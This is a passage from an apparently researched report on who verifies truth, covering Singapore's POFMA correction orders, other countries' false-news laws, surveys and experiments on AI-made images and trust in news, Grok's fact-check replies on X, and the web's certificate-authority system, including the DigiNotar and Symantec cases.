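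| Order | Who receives it | What it requires | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Whoever made or repeated the statement | Publish a notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform | Show a notice to users who saw the statement | 39 |
| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecom companies | Carry a notice to all users or readers | 5 |
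| Stop communication direction | Whoever made or repeated the statement | Stop communicating it in Singapore | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform | Block the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block a site | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform | Block a page that ignored the rules for repeat offenders | 3 |

The rules for repeat offenders apply to a site or page that has carried at least three falsehoods within six months. A minister can make it a "declared online location", which must display a warning and is barred from earning money. Losing its income may hurt a small news site more than having to publish the notices.

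Ministers have mostly used these powers to verify accuracy rather than to license publication. They have never used their power to make an author take down a statement, though the eight orders to block sites and pages did keep material from readers. Deliberately spreading a harmful falsehood is a separate crime, tried in court. A conviction carries up to five years in prison, or ten if the offender used bots or fake accounts.

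### Appealing against a minister

A recipient who objects must first ask the same minister to change or cancel the order. The recipient can go to the High Court only if the minister refuses, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime. The court can set it aside if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if it is technically impossible to comply. The court cannot set the order aside on the ground that it disagrees with the minister about the public interest.

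The Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2021, according to the Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*. The court reasoned that a correction order does not restrict free speech, because authors can leave their words online and add that they are challenging the order. It also ruled that the recipient has the burden of proof, and that an order can stand even if only one of several reasonable readings of an article is false.

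The burden of proof matters most when only the government has the evidence. The Online Citizen lost its case over a Malaysian group's claims, which it had repeated, about hangings in Changi Prison. One claim was that officers had instructions to kick the back of the prisoner's neck if the rope broke. A news site has little chance of finding evidence about an event that only prisoners and officials could witness. The recipient needs only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, but may be unable to find even that much.

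The court heard the opposition Singapore Democratic Party's appeal at the same time, and the party won in part. It had written about Singaporeans losing professional jobs. In its *Media Statement On Court of Appeal's Judgement on Singapore Democratic Party's POFMA*, the Ministry of Manpower announced that the minister had issued a new correction direction about one of the same Facebook posts.

### Who receives the orders

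Goh (2024) analyzed 163 orders in *Five years of Pofma*, written for the Straits Times, Singapore's main newspaper. Alex Tan Zhi Xiang, who ran several anti-government Facebook pages, had received 27. The Online Citizen and its successor had received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, the leader of a small opposition party, had received 12. Together they received 37% of the orders. Carol Soon, a researcher who gave evidence to parliament before the law passed, told Goh that although falsehoods are common online, the authorities generally act against prominent political figures and activists.

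More than a quarter of the orders concerned Covid-19, including false claims that the virus had closed a train station and that officials were hiding case numbers. Another 11 concerned a controversy over two ministers who rented large state-owned bungalows. During the 2020 election campaign, senior civil servants took over ministers' powers under the law and issued 20 correction directions. Foreign media can also receive orders. *The Star's Bloomberg issued Pofma order over article on good class bungalow transactions (2024)* reports that Tong ordered Bloomberg and three other outlets to correct statements about sales of luxury houses.

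These numbers do not prove that ministers apply the law unfairly, because government critics may make more false statements about the government than its supporters do. A fair test would sample equally false and equally harmful statements from both sides and compare how many led to orders, but nobody seems to have done this.

The government points out that The Online Citizen often doesn't contest its orders. In the *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026), the digital development and law ministries count 24 correction directions against the site and its affiliated pages in six years. The site challenged three in court and lost each time. The ministries gave this record as their reason for making it print a correction in the Straits Times. But going to court is expensive, and the site has to publish the notice anyway, so not contesting an order is weak evidence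 that it agrees. In *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), The Online Citizen complied with another order but argued that it had drawn inferences from public evidence, which the law should not treat as statements of fact.

In Singapore, the risk of capture has existed from the start, because a minister who rules on statements about the government has a conflict of interest.

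### Russia's law on reports about its army

Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false" information about its armed forces on March 4, 2022, eight days after it launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison if the report has serious consequences. Later that month parliament extended the law to other state bodies working abroad, such as embassies. The media regulator had already told news outlets to use only official Russian sources when covering the war.

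The Center for International Media Assistance's *Fighting Fake News* describes the case of Maria Ponomarenko, a Siberian journalist sentenced to six years in prison in February 2023 for writing on Telegram that Russian aircraft had bombed a theater in Mariupol where civilians were sheltering. Russia's defense ministry denied the attack, but Amnesty International investigated and concluded that Russian forces had almost certainly carried it out.

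The independence of the courts and the severity of the punishment affect people more than the number of powers in the statute. Chesterman scores countries from 0 to 20 on the scope and powers of their laws, and Singapore gets the maximum, along with China and Syria, while Russia scores lower. The Russian law also gives the accused more formal protection, because prosecutors have to convince a court that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it, while a Singaporean minister can order a correction first and leave the recipient to appeal. But Russian courts have treated the defense ministry's account as the truth, and a speaker who contradicts it as a liar. A Singaporean who complies with a correction order can keep publishing, and readers can compare both versions.

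### What stopped similar bodies elsewhere

In April 2023 India's government gave itself the power to appoint a unit to fact-check information about its own business. If the unit called a post fake, false or misleading, a platform that left it up could lose its protection from lawsuits over what users write. The unit could not order anyone to delete a post, and the government said platforms could add a disclaimer instead. But a platform gains almost nothing from any single post, so deleting a flagged one would usually be the safest choice.

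The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on the case in January 2024. In March the government appointed its press bureau's fact-checkers as the unit, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day. In September a third High Court judge broke the tie against the government. The judge found that the words "fake, false or misleading" were too vague, that the government would be the judge in its own case, and that there was no good reason to police claims about the government online but not in print. The government could still appeal to the Supreme Court, and the ruling did not stop the bureau from publishing fact-checks without legal force, as it had since 2019.

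The US Disinformation Governance Board ended before any court ruled on it. The Department of Homeland Security announced the board in April 2022 to coordinate the department's existing work, for example against smugglers who lied to migrants. The board had no power to make anyone remove or correct a statement, but the department explained this poorly. Republicans called the board a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and some civil liberties groups were alarmed too. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August, after an advisory council had found no need for it. As when Andrew Jackson vetoed the national bank, distrust of the proposed authority was stronger than the wish to control falsehoods.

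Malaysian Prime Minister Najib Razak's government passed a law against false news in 2018, shortly before an election, while he was dismissing corruption allegations as fake news. He lost the election, and the new government repealed the law in 2019.

The American board had by far the weakest powers of these bodies and collapsed the fastest, so the extent of their powers did not decide which survived. Opponents of the bodies that collapsed could use independent courts, a hostile press or a competitive election. In Singapore, by contrast, the ruling party had won 83 of 89 elected seats in parliament at the last election before the law passed.

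### Does the public want government to restrict false information?

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or protect that freedom, even if false information spreads. Support for restriction rose from 39% in 2018 to 48% in 2021 and 55% in 2023, then fell to 51% in early 2025.

The parties barely differed in 2018, when 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans favored restriction. By 2023 the figures were 70% and 39%. In 2025 the gap was about half as wide, mainly because fewer Democrats favored restriction after Donald Trump returned to office. People may be more willing to give this power to a government they support. But this cannot fully explain the gap, because Democrats still favored restriction more than Republicans did under Trump.

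About half of Americans will accept some loss of freedom in return for fewer falsehoods, which supports the demand claim but is much weaker support for a central verifier. The question does not specify who would decide what was false, and a person could choose restriction while thinking only of action against foreign bots or fraud. The outcry over the board came while support for restriction in general was rising.

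Singapore's public seems lukewarm about the results. In a survey of about 2,000 people that Soon ran after the 2020 election, 39% were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online during the campaign, 41% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 20% disagreed. Some people do use the system voluntarily, though. MDDI (2025) told parliament that the public had sent the POFMA Office 1,276 reports of possible falsehoods in about four years, or fewer than one a day.

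### Distrust or pretext?

Governments have serious reasons to act against false claims. False rumors on WhatsApp led mobs in India to kill several people in 2018, and false claims about vaccines have discouraged people from getting vaccinated. A rumor about a closed station or a hidden outbreak can cause harm within hours, long before a court could hear a case. The Singaporean government also argues that false claims spread more widely than corrections and reach people who never saw the original post. Putting a notice beside the claim is a mild response, but it may not be a fast one. Goh found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after the post, although the most common delay was one day.

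Responding to real harm from false news does not require a minister to decide what is true. After the killings in India, WhatsApp limited how often users could forward a message, which slows all rumors without anyone judging whether they are true. Research that Chesterman cites found that such limits delay false information but do not stop organized campaigns.

Chesterman found that early laws against false news were slightly more common where fewer people were online, and that they tended to come from poorer and less free countries. Less free countries also gave their officials broader powers. If distrust of online information had caused these laws, they should have come first where people relied most on the internet. This instead suggests that rulers who already wanted control were the quickest to act. The evidence is indirect because internet use is a poor measure of distrust, and Chesterman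 did not compare the laws with surveys of trust. The pattern has also changed, and the number of countries with a law is now growing fastest in a mainly Western group, where it rose from 2 in 2016 to 14 in 2023.

Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of why governments passed these laws. Twenty-six gave revelations about harm on social media as a reason, 25 gave governments' desire to control information, and some gave both. Fewer mentioned politicians and media who popularized the term "fake news", or the influence of Western countries. These totals reflect what scholars writing in English have emphasized, so they don't measure how much each cause mattered. The review also describes how the causes could work together, with concern in democracies giving less democratic governments a respectable reason for powers they may have wanted anyway. Malaysia cited France, Germany and Britain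 when it proposed its law, and Kyrgyzstan cited the same three countries.

Laws against false news often treat distrust as the harm to prevent. Myanmar's draft law would punish people who set out to cause public panic, distrust or social division. A Greek law covers false news that could shake confidence in the economy or the country's defenses. When Singapore's parliament debated its law, the law minister warned of "a serious loss of trust in governments", though Singaporeans trusted their government much more than people in most countries trusted theirs. These governments feared that the public would believe their critics, much as Charles II's ministers did when they brought back press licensing in 1662. That fear is different from a breakdown of trust in which the public no longer knows what to believe and asks for a verifier.

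A government that wanted its Covid law only for the emergency should give up the power afterward, so repeal is a rough way to tell an emergency measure from a pretext. Chesterman counted 11 laws that covered public health in 2019 and 33 in 2020, and governments had repealed at least eight of them by the end of 2023. Some of the others may have expired or fallen out of use, but if a law remains in force, officials can use it in the next emergency without asking parliament again.

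## Has AI-made content broken trust, and where do people turn?

Governments that pass laws against false news often say they are responding to a loss of trust. Surveys and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether AI has caused one. They measure whether AI-made content fools people, whether it makes them trust everything less, and whether it leads them to change the sources they use. Being fooled does little to create demand for a verifier, because people who don't know they have been fooled see nothing to check. For the demand claim to hold, people must lose trust and then turn to someone who can do the checking.

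### Being fooled

Most people cannot pick out good AI-generated pictures. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, gave its readers in early 2025. Readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real picture and one made by AI. For each pair, they could answer that AI had made the left picture, the right one, both or neither. They were right 28% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing. Only about 2% got all three right.

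The quiz was harder than ordinary life in one respect, because readers normally see a picture with a caption and the publisher's name. But it suggests that looking closely at a picture is no longer a useful way to tell whether it is real, so people who want to know have to rely on someone else.

### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories and found that trust in news was at its lowest since the survey began measuring it in 2015. Only 37% of people said they trusted the news (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). But people still largely trust the news providers they know best, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the survey.

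A survey like this cannot show that AI caused the fall, because politicians' attacks on the press and many other things changed over the same years. It also fits poorly with the demand claim, that distrust sends people to verifiers. Social media and video networks, which 54% of people now use for news, overtook the websites and apps of news organizations, which have editors and fact-checkers. Convenience probably explains much of this, and some of what people see on social media comes from established newspapers. But many people evidently can distrust the news and still get it from places where nobody has checked it.

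### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The German quiz was part of an experiment that tests the demand claim more directly, because it recorded what readers did after they were given a reason to doubt. Campante and colleagues, one of whom works for the newspaper, recruited readers between February 25 and March 9, 2025, through an email to subscribers and a pop-up shown to 1% of website visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 94% were subscribers.

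The researchers randomly gave about half of the readers the quiz on AI pictures. The others saw similar news pictures, all real, and had to say which country each came from. This second quiz was much easier, with 88% of answers correct, so the groups differed in their scores as well as in what they learned about AI. But among readers who took the easier quiz, those who found it hard behaved much like those who did not. The researchers could also track later website visits and subscription cancellations for about 6,000 readers.

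The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered their trust in the media by much less, about 0.05 standard deviations on average across six outlets and platforms. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported a fall of 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. Readers lost a little trust in all six, including public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild, Instagram and the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, whose score fell by about 0.02 from 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 3.

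Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. In the first three days after the quiz, they made about 2.5% more daily visits than the comparison group, but by the second week the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 97% of those who took the AI quiz still subscribed, compared with 96% of the others. That is roughly a third fewer cancellations, though with about 3,000 people in each group, the difference is fewer than 40 people. The researchers estimate that keeping these extra subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

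Campante and colleagues explain how trust in a newspaper can fall while demand for it rises. Suppose 5% of the pictures in a careful newspaper are misleading, compared with 20% in a social media feed. Easily made fakes then raise the share to 8% in the newspaper, which catches most of them, and to 40% in the feed, which does not. A sensible reader now trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 15 to 32 percentage points, so it is more worth paying for.

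This is good evidence that doubt can make people value a verifier, but weaker evidence that it makes them look for one, since nearly all of these readers had already chosen the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The extra visits came from heavy readers, who already opened its pages about 11 times a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. Someone who relied on another newspaper, or on a partisan commentator, might have responded to the same quiz by holding on to that source instead. If that happened across a whole country, there would be many verifiers, each with a more loyal following.

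The experiment therefore supports the demand claim but not the centralization claim, because the newspaper has rivals and its readers can cancel. The market could still produce concentration later. In an extension of Campante and colleagues' model, outlets good at catching fakes can raise their prices and still sell more, while weaker outlets have to cut theirs. If checking pictures becomes expensive, only a few large publishers may be able to afford it.

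The attitudes may not last either. In a second survey of 1,683 new participants in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. Either the effect had faded or readers no longer needed a quiz to learn how good AI pictures were. The AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a larger trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. One group received an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received a link to an unrelated story, and a third received nothing. Comparing the last two groups should show how much simply getting an email from the newspaper brings readers back. The trial ended in October 2025, but the registry has no results yet.

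### The liar's dividend

Politicians can benefit from the existence of deepfakes by calling real evidence fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found only one earlier series of experiments on whether this works. In 2021 and 2022, Schiff and colleagues presented more than 15,000 American adults with a real embarrassing statement by one of four former politicians, either in text or on video. Many then read a reply, written by the researchers in the politician's name, that falsely dismissed the story as fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

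Both versions of the false denial worked against written stories. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no reply refused to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favorable. The denials failed in three of the four tests against video, but in the other, in November 2022, blaming opponents produced a modest gain. The denials did not reliably lower trust in the media. In a further experiment, a fact-check could erase the liar's gains, which matters for the demand claim because it means a verifier people listen to can do some good.

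The video results are now partly out of date, because when the experiments began, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, and convincing ones were hard to make. Grohmann and colleagues tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.1 to 4.4 out of 7, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology. They were also more likely to suspect that someone had manipulated the video.

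Denying a real video can therefore work better than apologizing for it. The experiment doesn't show whether lying works better than silence, because no politician in it stayed silent and an apology, unlike silence, admits the offense. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of denial's advantage over apology. As in the American experiments, the lie had no clear effect on general trust in the media.

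### A senator's video

In early February 2026 a short video appeared to show Adams Oshiomhole, a Nigerian senator, massaging a woman's foot on a private jet. It spread quickly, partly because he had recently said in an interview that food was becoming too cheap. According to Nigerian Bulletin, his media office called it a "poorly crafted and edited fake AI video" and asked for social media regulation.

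In *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated*, the fact-checking organization Dubawa reports that one detection tool found no trace of AI in the clip, another gave an inconclusive result and a third could not analyze it. Dubawa's own multimedia experts thought someone had filmed it with a hidden camera. The South African influencer who posted the video reportedly wrote on Instagram that it "wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Dubawa concluded that the video was "likely real", which is more cautious than its headline. The Whistler's *FACT-CHECK* also found that AI had not generated it.

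Another verifier disagreed. Gatekeepers News' *EBS Morning Drive Flags Viral Oshiomhole Jet Video With Lady As Deepfake* reports that a program on Edo Broadcasting Service, in the state Oshiomhole once governed, used AI-assisted tools and declared the video a deepfake. The senator's supporters and opponents could therefore each cite a check that backed their side. Dubawa found the same split in comments on the senator's statement. The affair also gave his office a reason to ask for more control over social media, although the fact-checkers thought the false information had come from that office.

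People do not always believe claims that a real recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan to a public figure, Ardol, who had dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim. They thought AI could not have produced the inside jokes and local slang, and many pointed to Ardol's poor reputation. The first reason will weaken as AI improves, but Ardol's reputation does not depend on the technology.

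### Asking a chatbot

Fact-checkers need hours or days to examine a video, while a chatbot answers in seconds. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post by tagging Grok, X's AI assistant, and asking "is this true?" Grok then answers publicly under the question. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests in a 10% sample from January and February 2026. That implies about 8,000 requests a day, counting only four common ways of asking.

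Few people make a habit of asking Grok to verify information. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something, and 77% of users called on Grok just once. The answers usually reached very few people besides the person who asked.

Use of chatbots for news in general is growing but still limited. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found that 10% of people use them for news. Press Gazette reports that the survey's figures ranged from 4% in Britain to 14% in South Korea, and that only a fifth of people trust chatbots' answers, far fewer than trust the news. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true. Among people who click from a chatbot's answer to a source, 44% do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder.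 Many users seem to rely on chatbots but check their answers, as Nguyen's walker tests each step on muddy ground.

Their caution is reasonable, though the evidence on accuracy is hard to interpret. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so the posts were evidently hard to judge. Newer models may do better.

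To compare Grok with a rival, Wack and Warren had a model from the AI company Perplexity judge several hundred of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both models may have relied on the same mistaken web page. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, so users often had little to check.

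Most surprisingly, when Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true. Grok may be wrong, and some people who ask "is this true?" are only mocking the post. Still, the figure fits with headline experiments, which found that people lean toward disbelief. If about half of what people question is accurate, a verifier that only looks for falsehoods will leave many of their doubts unanswered.

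### Who controls the answers?

X's other verification system, Community Notes, looks for falsehoods. Thousands of volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, but X decides which kinds of notes the public can see. Under its rules, a note can't appear under a post if it says the post is *not* misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 of these notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and ordinary readers could see none of them. Volunteers had written at least one note of any kind on 15.6% of the questioned posts, but only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed one. X stopped giving confirming notes a status in 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need them. It later restored part of the process and says it plans to let such notes appear.

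Grok concentrates this power further, because the company supplies the verdict as well as the rules. The company can alter the answers everyone receives by changing the model, and users may be unable to tell. It can also limit who gets an answer. Wack and Warren note that at busy times Grok now replies only to paying subscribers, which was not the case when they collected their data.

Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) argue in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* that a handful of AI companies have become the arbiters of truth, much as the Catholic Church was in Galileo's time. The comparison helps show how an institution can shape which views people take seriously without refuting the others. But the Church could put Galileo on trial, whereas people can ignore a chatbot or ask a different one. On the measures of centralization used for the historical cases, chatbots score high for the power to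 change or withdraw a verdict and low for compulsion.

Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests on X for fact-checks from the AI chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. This split looks more like the beginning of two partisan verifiers than of one central verifier, although it may partly reflect who had heard of each product.

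Several chatbots may also be less independent of one another than they seem. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that people may come to depend on AI systems that depend on other AI systems, with less and less human review. If several chatbots learn from the same text and search the same websites, an error in one is likely to appear in the others. Marchal and colleagues work for Google, which sells such systems, so the warning does not come from the industry's rivals. But it is a forecast, and the paper does not measure how far this dependence has gone.

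A chatbot can also carry another verifier's judgements to a wider public. Pew describes a chatbot from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which uses only sources the company considers reliable. This may well make its answers more accurate, but it would also exclude any publisher with a bad rating, and readers would not see the rating or the reasons for it unless they looked. A verifier of accuracy would then be acting much like a licensor for everyone who relied on that chatbot.

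### Are the fears overstated?

Some researchers think that people worry about misinformation more than the problem warrants. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern is fairly high. The research on exposure dates from 2022, before AI image generators were in wide use, so it is weak evidence of how many fakes people see now.

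Requests to Grok provide newer evidence. Wack and Warren found that about 90% of the questions Grok answered were about whether a claim was true, and only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. The 5% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this". Someone who suspected a deepfake would be more likely to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", which their search would have missed.

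The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment is stronger support for the skeptics. Trust fell by only 0.05 standard deviations among readers who had just failed to recognize AI pictures. In a country where 39% of people trusted the news, a fall of that size would lower the figure to about 37%. The quiz contained no misleading news and lowered trust merely by reminding readers how good fakes had become, so public warnings about AI may cause some of the damage that people attribute to AI itself. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation made people more doubtful of true claims as well as false ones.

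Newspapers that earn money from worried readers and governments that want more control over the press have a reason to keep people worried about fakes, but the worry may still be justified. The experiment lasted four minutes, so it cannot show the effect of seeing fakes every day for years. Most of the participants were also loyal readers of a respected newspaper, and people who trust no outlet to begin with might react quite differently.

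When recordings no longer count as proof on their own, newsrooms, courts and businesses have to put more resources into establishing what happened. Ferrara calls this an "epistemic tax", and surveys of trust would miss it. Dubawa, for example, needed several detection tools and a panel of experts to conclude that a video about 30 seconds long was "likely real". That work leaves it less time to check other material, even if its readers trust it as much as before.

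## What did the web's certificate system do to power over trust?

Checking who controls a website is much easier than checking a video. A web browser does it in a fraction of a second, at no charge to the user. The check depends on digital signatures, certificates, certificate authorities and trust lists, which C2PA also uses for photographs. The web has relied on them since the mid-1990s, which makes it the closest technical precedent for authenticating media.

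### How a browser checks a site

Suppose a customer types in a bank's address. The bank's server sends its certificate, which names the bank's domain. The browser checks that the name matches the address, that the certificate has not expired, and that it leads back to an authority on the browser's trust list. The server also signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the certificate's private key. If these checks succeed, the two sides encrypt their connection, and nobody in between can read or change what they send.

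According to *User-Centric IT Security* (2015), average users cannot tell whether an unknown certificate is valid, and most dismiss the browser's warning. Many also misunderstand what a successful check means. It shows only that they have reached whoever controls the domain, so a swindler who registers a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it. Google dropped the padlock symbol from Chrome's address bar in 2023 because people took it to mean that a site was trustworthy.

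The system's main weakness is that any authority on the list can vouch for any site, as *User Profiles* (2025) explains. The bank may have chosen a careful authority, but the browser would accept a certificate in the bank's name from any of the others. Adding authorities therefore makes the system weaker. If each authority has a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 1% with 10 authorities and about 10% with 100. An impostor on the web needs to fool only one authority, whereas a fraud in the stock market that Shapiro described had to get past several guardians.

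An impostor with a false certificate also has to intercept the victim's connection. Internet providers can do this easily, and so can governments that control them.

### The fall of DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 a hacker took over its servers and issued at least 531 false certificates, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security company Fox-IT. The false certificates carried the names of Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA, Mossad and other certificate authorities.

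The hacker created the most damaging false certificate, which worked for every Google address, on July 10. In August someone used it to pose as Google to people in Iran. Browsers normally ask an authority whether it has revoked a certificate, so DigiNotar's logs recorded requests from the victims' browsers. The requests about this certificate came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Many people can share one address, so the number of victims is unknown. The interceptor could have read their email and copied login cookies to get back into their accounts later. Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* quotes researchers who found false DigiNotar certificates on more than 40 networks belonging to Iranian internet providers and universities. Somebody with access to much of the country's network was probably involved, though Prins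 does not name a culprit.

An Iranian user exposed the false certificate by asking on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Few other sites had this protection.

DigiNotar had noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it had no record of the one used in Iran. When a browser checked a certificate missing from the records, DigiNotar's server returned the standard response, "good". The company changed this to "revoked" only on September 1. One weak password gave access to all the servers, although they stood in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping.

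Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons why Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar permanently. The company had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had exempted the Dutch government's certificates at the request of the government, which believed they were safe. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, so Mozilla removed those certificates too. Mozilla then added DigiNotar to a list of explicitly distrusted authorities, because another authority could otherwise have restored trust in it by vouching for it (Mozilla, 2011). Google and Microsoft also stopped trusting DigiNotar. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, this effectively put its certificate operation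 out of business. The company went bankrupt the same month.

In a comment on Mozilla's announcement, one reader complained that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and hurting DigiNotar's innocent customers. A Mozilla developer replied that no company had a right to a place on the list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The second point was weak because the other main browsers had made the same decision.

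Other readers asked why Mozilla had spared Comodo, a much larger authority that had also issued false certificates that year after a break-in. Some suspected it was too big to punish. But Comodo had told the browser makers immediately, so its honesty could also explain the difference. A case in which a large authority had hidden its failures would better test whether size mattered, and one arose a few years later.

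### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that nobody would have to rely on an authority's own records again. It uses transparency logs, which are public records that anyone can read and add to but nobody can secretly alter. A certificate now goes through these steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs, run by different organizations.
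2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it doesn't carry enough timestamps from logs the browser recognizes.
5. Programs called monitors read every new entry and alert site owners to certificates in their name.

*Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a test site whose certificate deliberately lacks a timestamp, and Chrome treats it as untrusted. Chrome will therefore reject a false certificate for a newspaper's site if the attacker leaves it out of the logs. If the attacker logs it, the newspaper can get an alert naming an authority it has never dealt with, ask that authority to revoke the certificate, and complain to the browser makers. DigiNotar's false Google certificate lasted seven weeks, but Google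 would probably have spotted it in a log within a day or two.

The logs must also be trustworthy, and hashing helps by making changes to their past entries detectable. A log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, would hash each one, then hash A's and B's hashes together and do the same for C and D. It would then hash those two results together to get a top hash, which it would sign and publish. Changing or deleting C would change the combined hash of C and D, and therefore the top hash. Anyone who had saved the old signed top hash could prove that the log had rewritten its history.

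Nobody has to download the whole log to check it. To prove that C is there, the log supplies D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The checker computes the rest and compares the result with the published top hash. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to this proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. When the log grows, a similar proof can show that the new version contains all of the old one in the same order.

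A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to the public and another to a chosen victim. Each version would be internally consistent, so people can detect this only by comparing the top hashes they have received, and few do so routinely. Certificate Transparency also doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can use one until somebody notices and acts. A small charity that hasn't set up alerts may never notice. A lookalike site's certificate also appears in the log as a normal entry.

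### Symantec

In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued it and said it was an internal test. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 1, 2016.

In January 2017 a researcher who had searched the logs posted a list of further suspicious certificates on a public mailing list. The security journalist Hanno Böck reported that some came from Crosscert, a South Korean company that Symantec had given access to its systems. Several companies turned out to have such access without enough supervision. Together they had issued about 30,000 certificates, though most of these were not necessarily false. Symantec had known about some of the problems but had not reported them.

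Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable after months of public debate. From April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when the company was first required to log every certificate it issued. From October 2018, it would reject almost all the others. Websites could get replacements from any other authority that Chrome accepted. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

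Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but they kept trusting Symantec for more than a year because of its size. Symantec's size did not save its certificate business, however, which counts against the suspicion that browser makers punish only small authorities.

Google had a possible conflict of interest, because it had announced in January 2017 that it would run its own certificate authority. But the evidence against Symantec was public, and Symantec's certificate business went to DigiCert, not Google. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision to phase out Symantec's certificates as a consensus among browser makers. Chromium is Google's browser project, so this account is not independent, but Mozilla and Apple also phased out the certificates.

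### Where the power settled

Certificate authorities once looked like the web's central verifiers. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes past concerns about their business model and about why browsers accepted particular authorities. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority launched in 2015, made certificates free and automatic. The table below shows five authorities' market shares from W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities*.

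| Authority | January 2016 | January 2024 | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | under 0.1% | 9.2% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| IdenTrust | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
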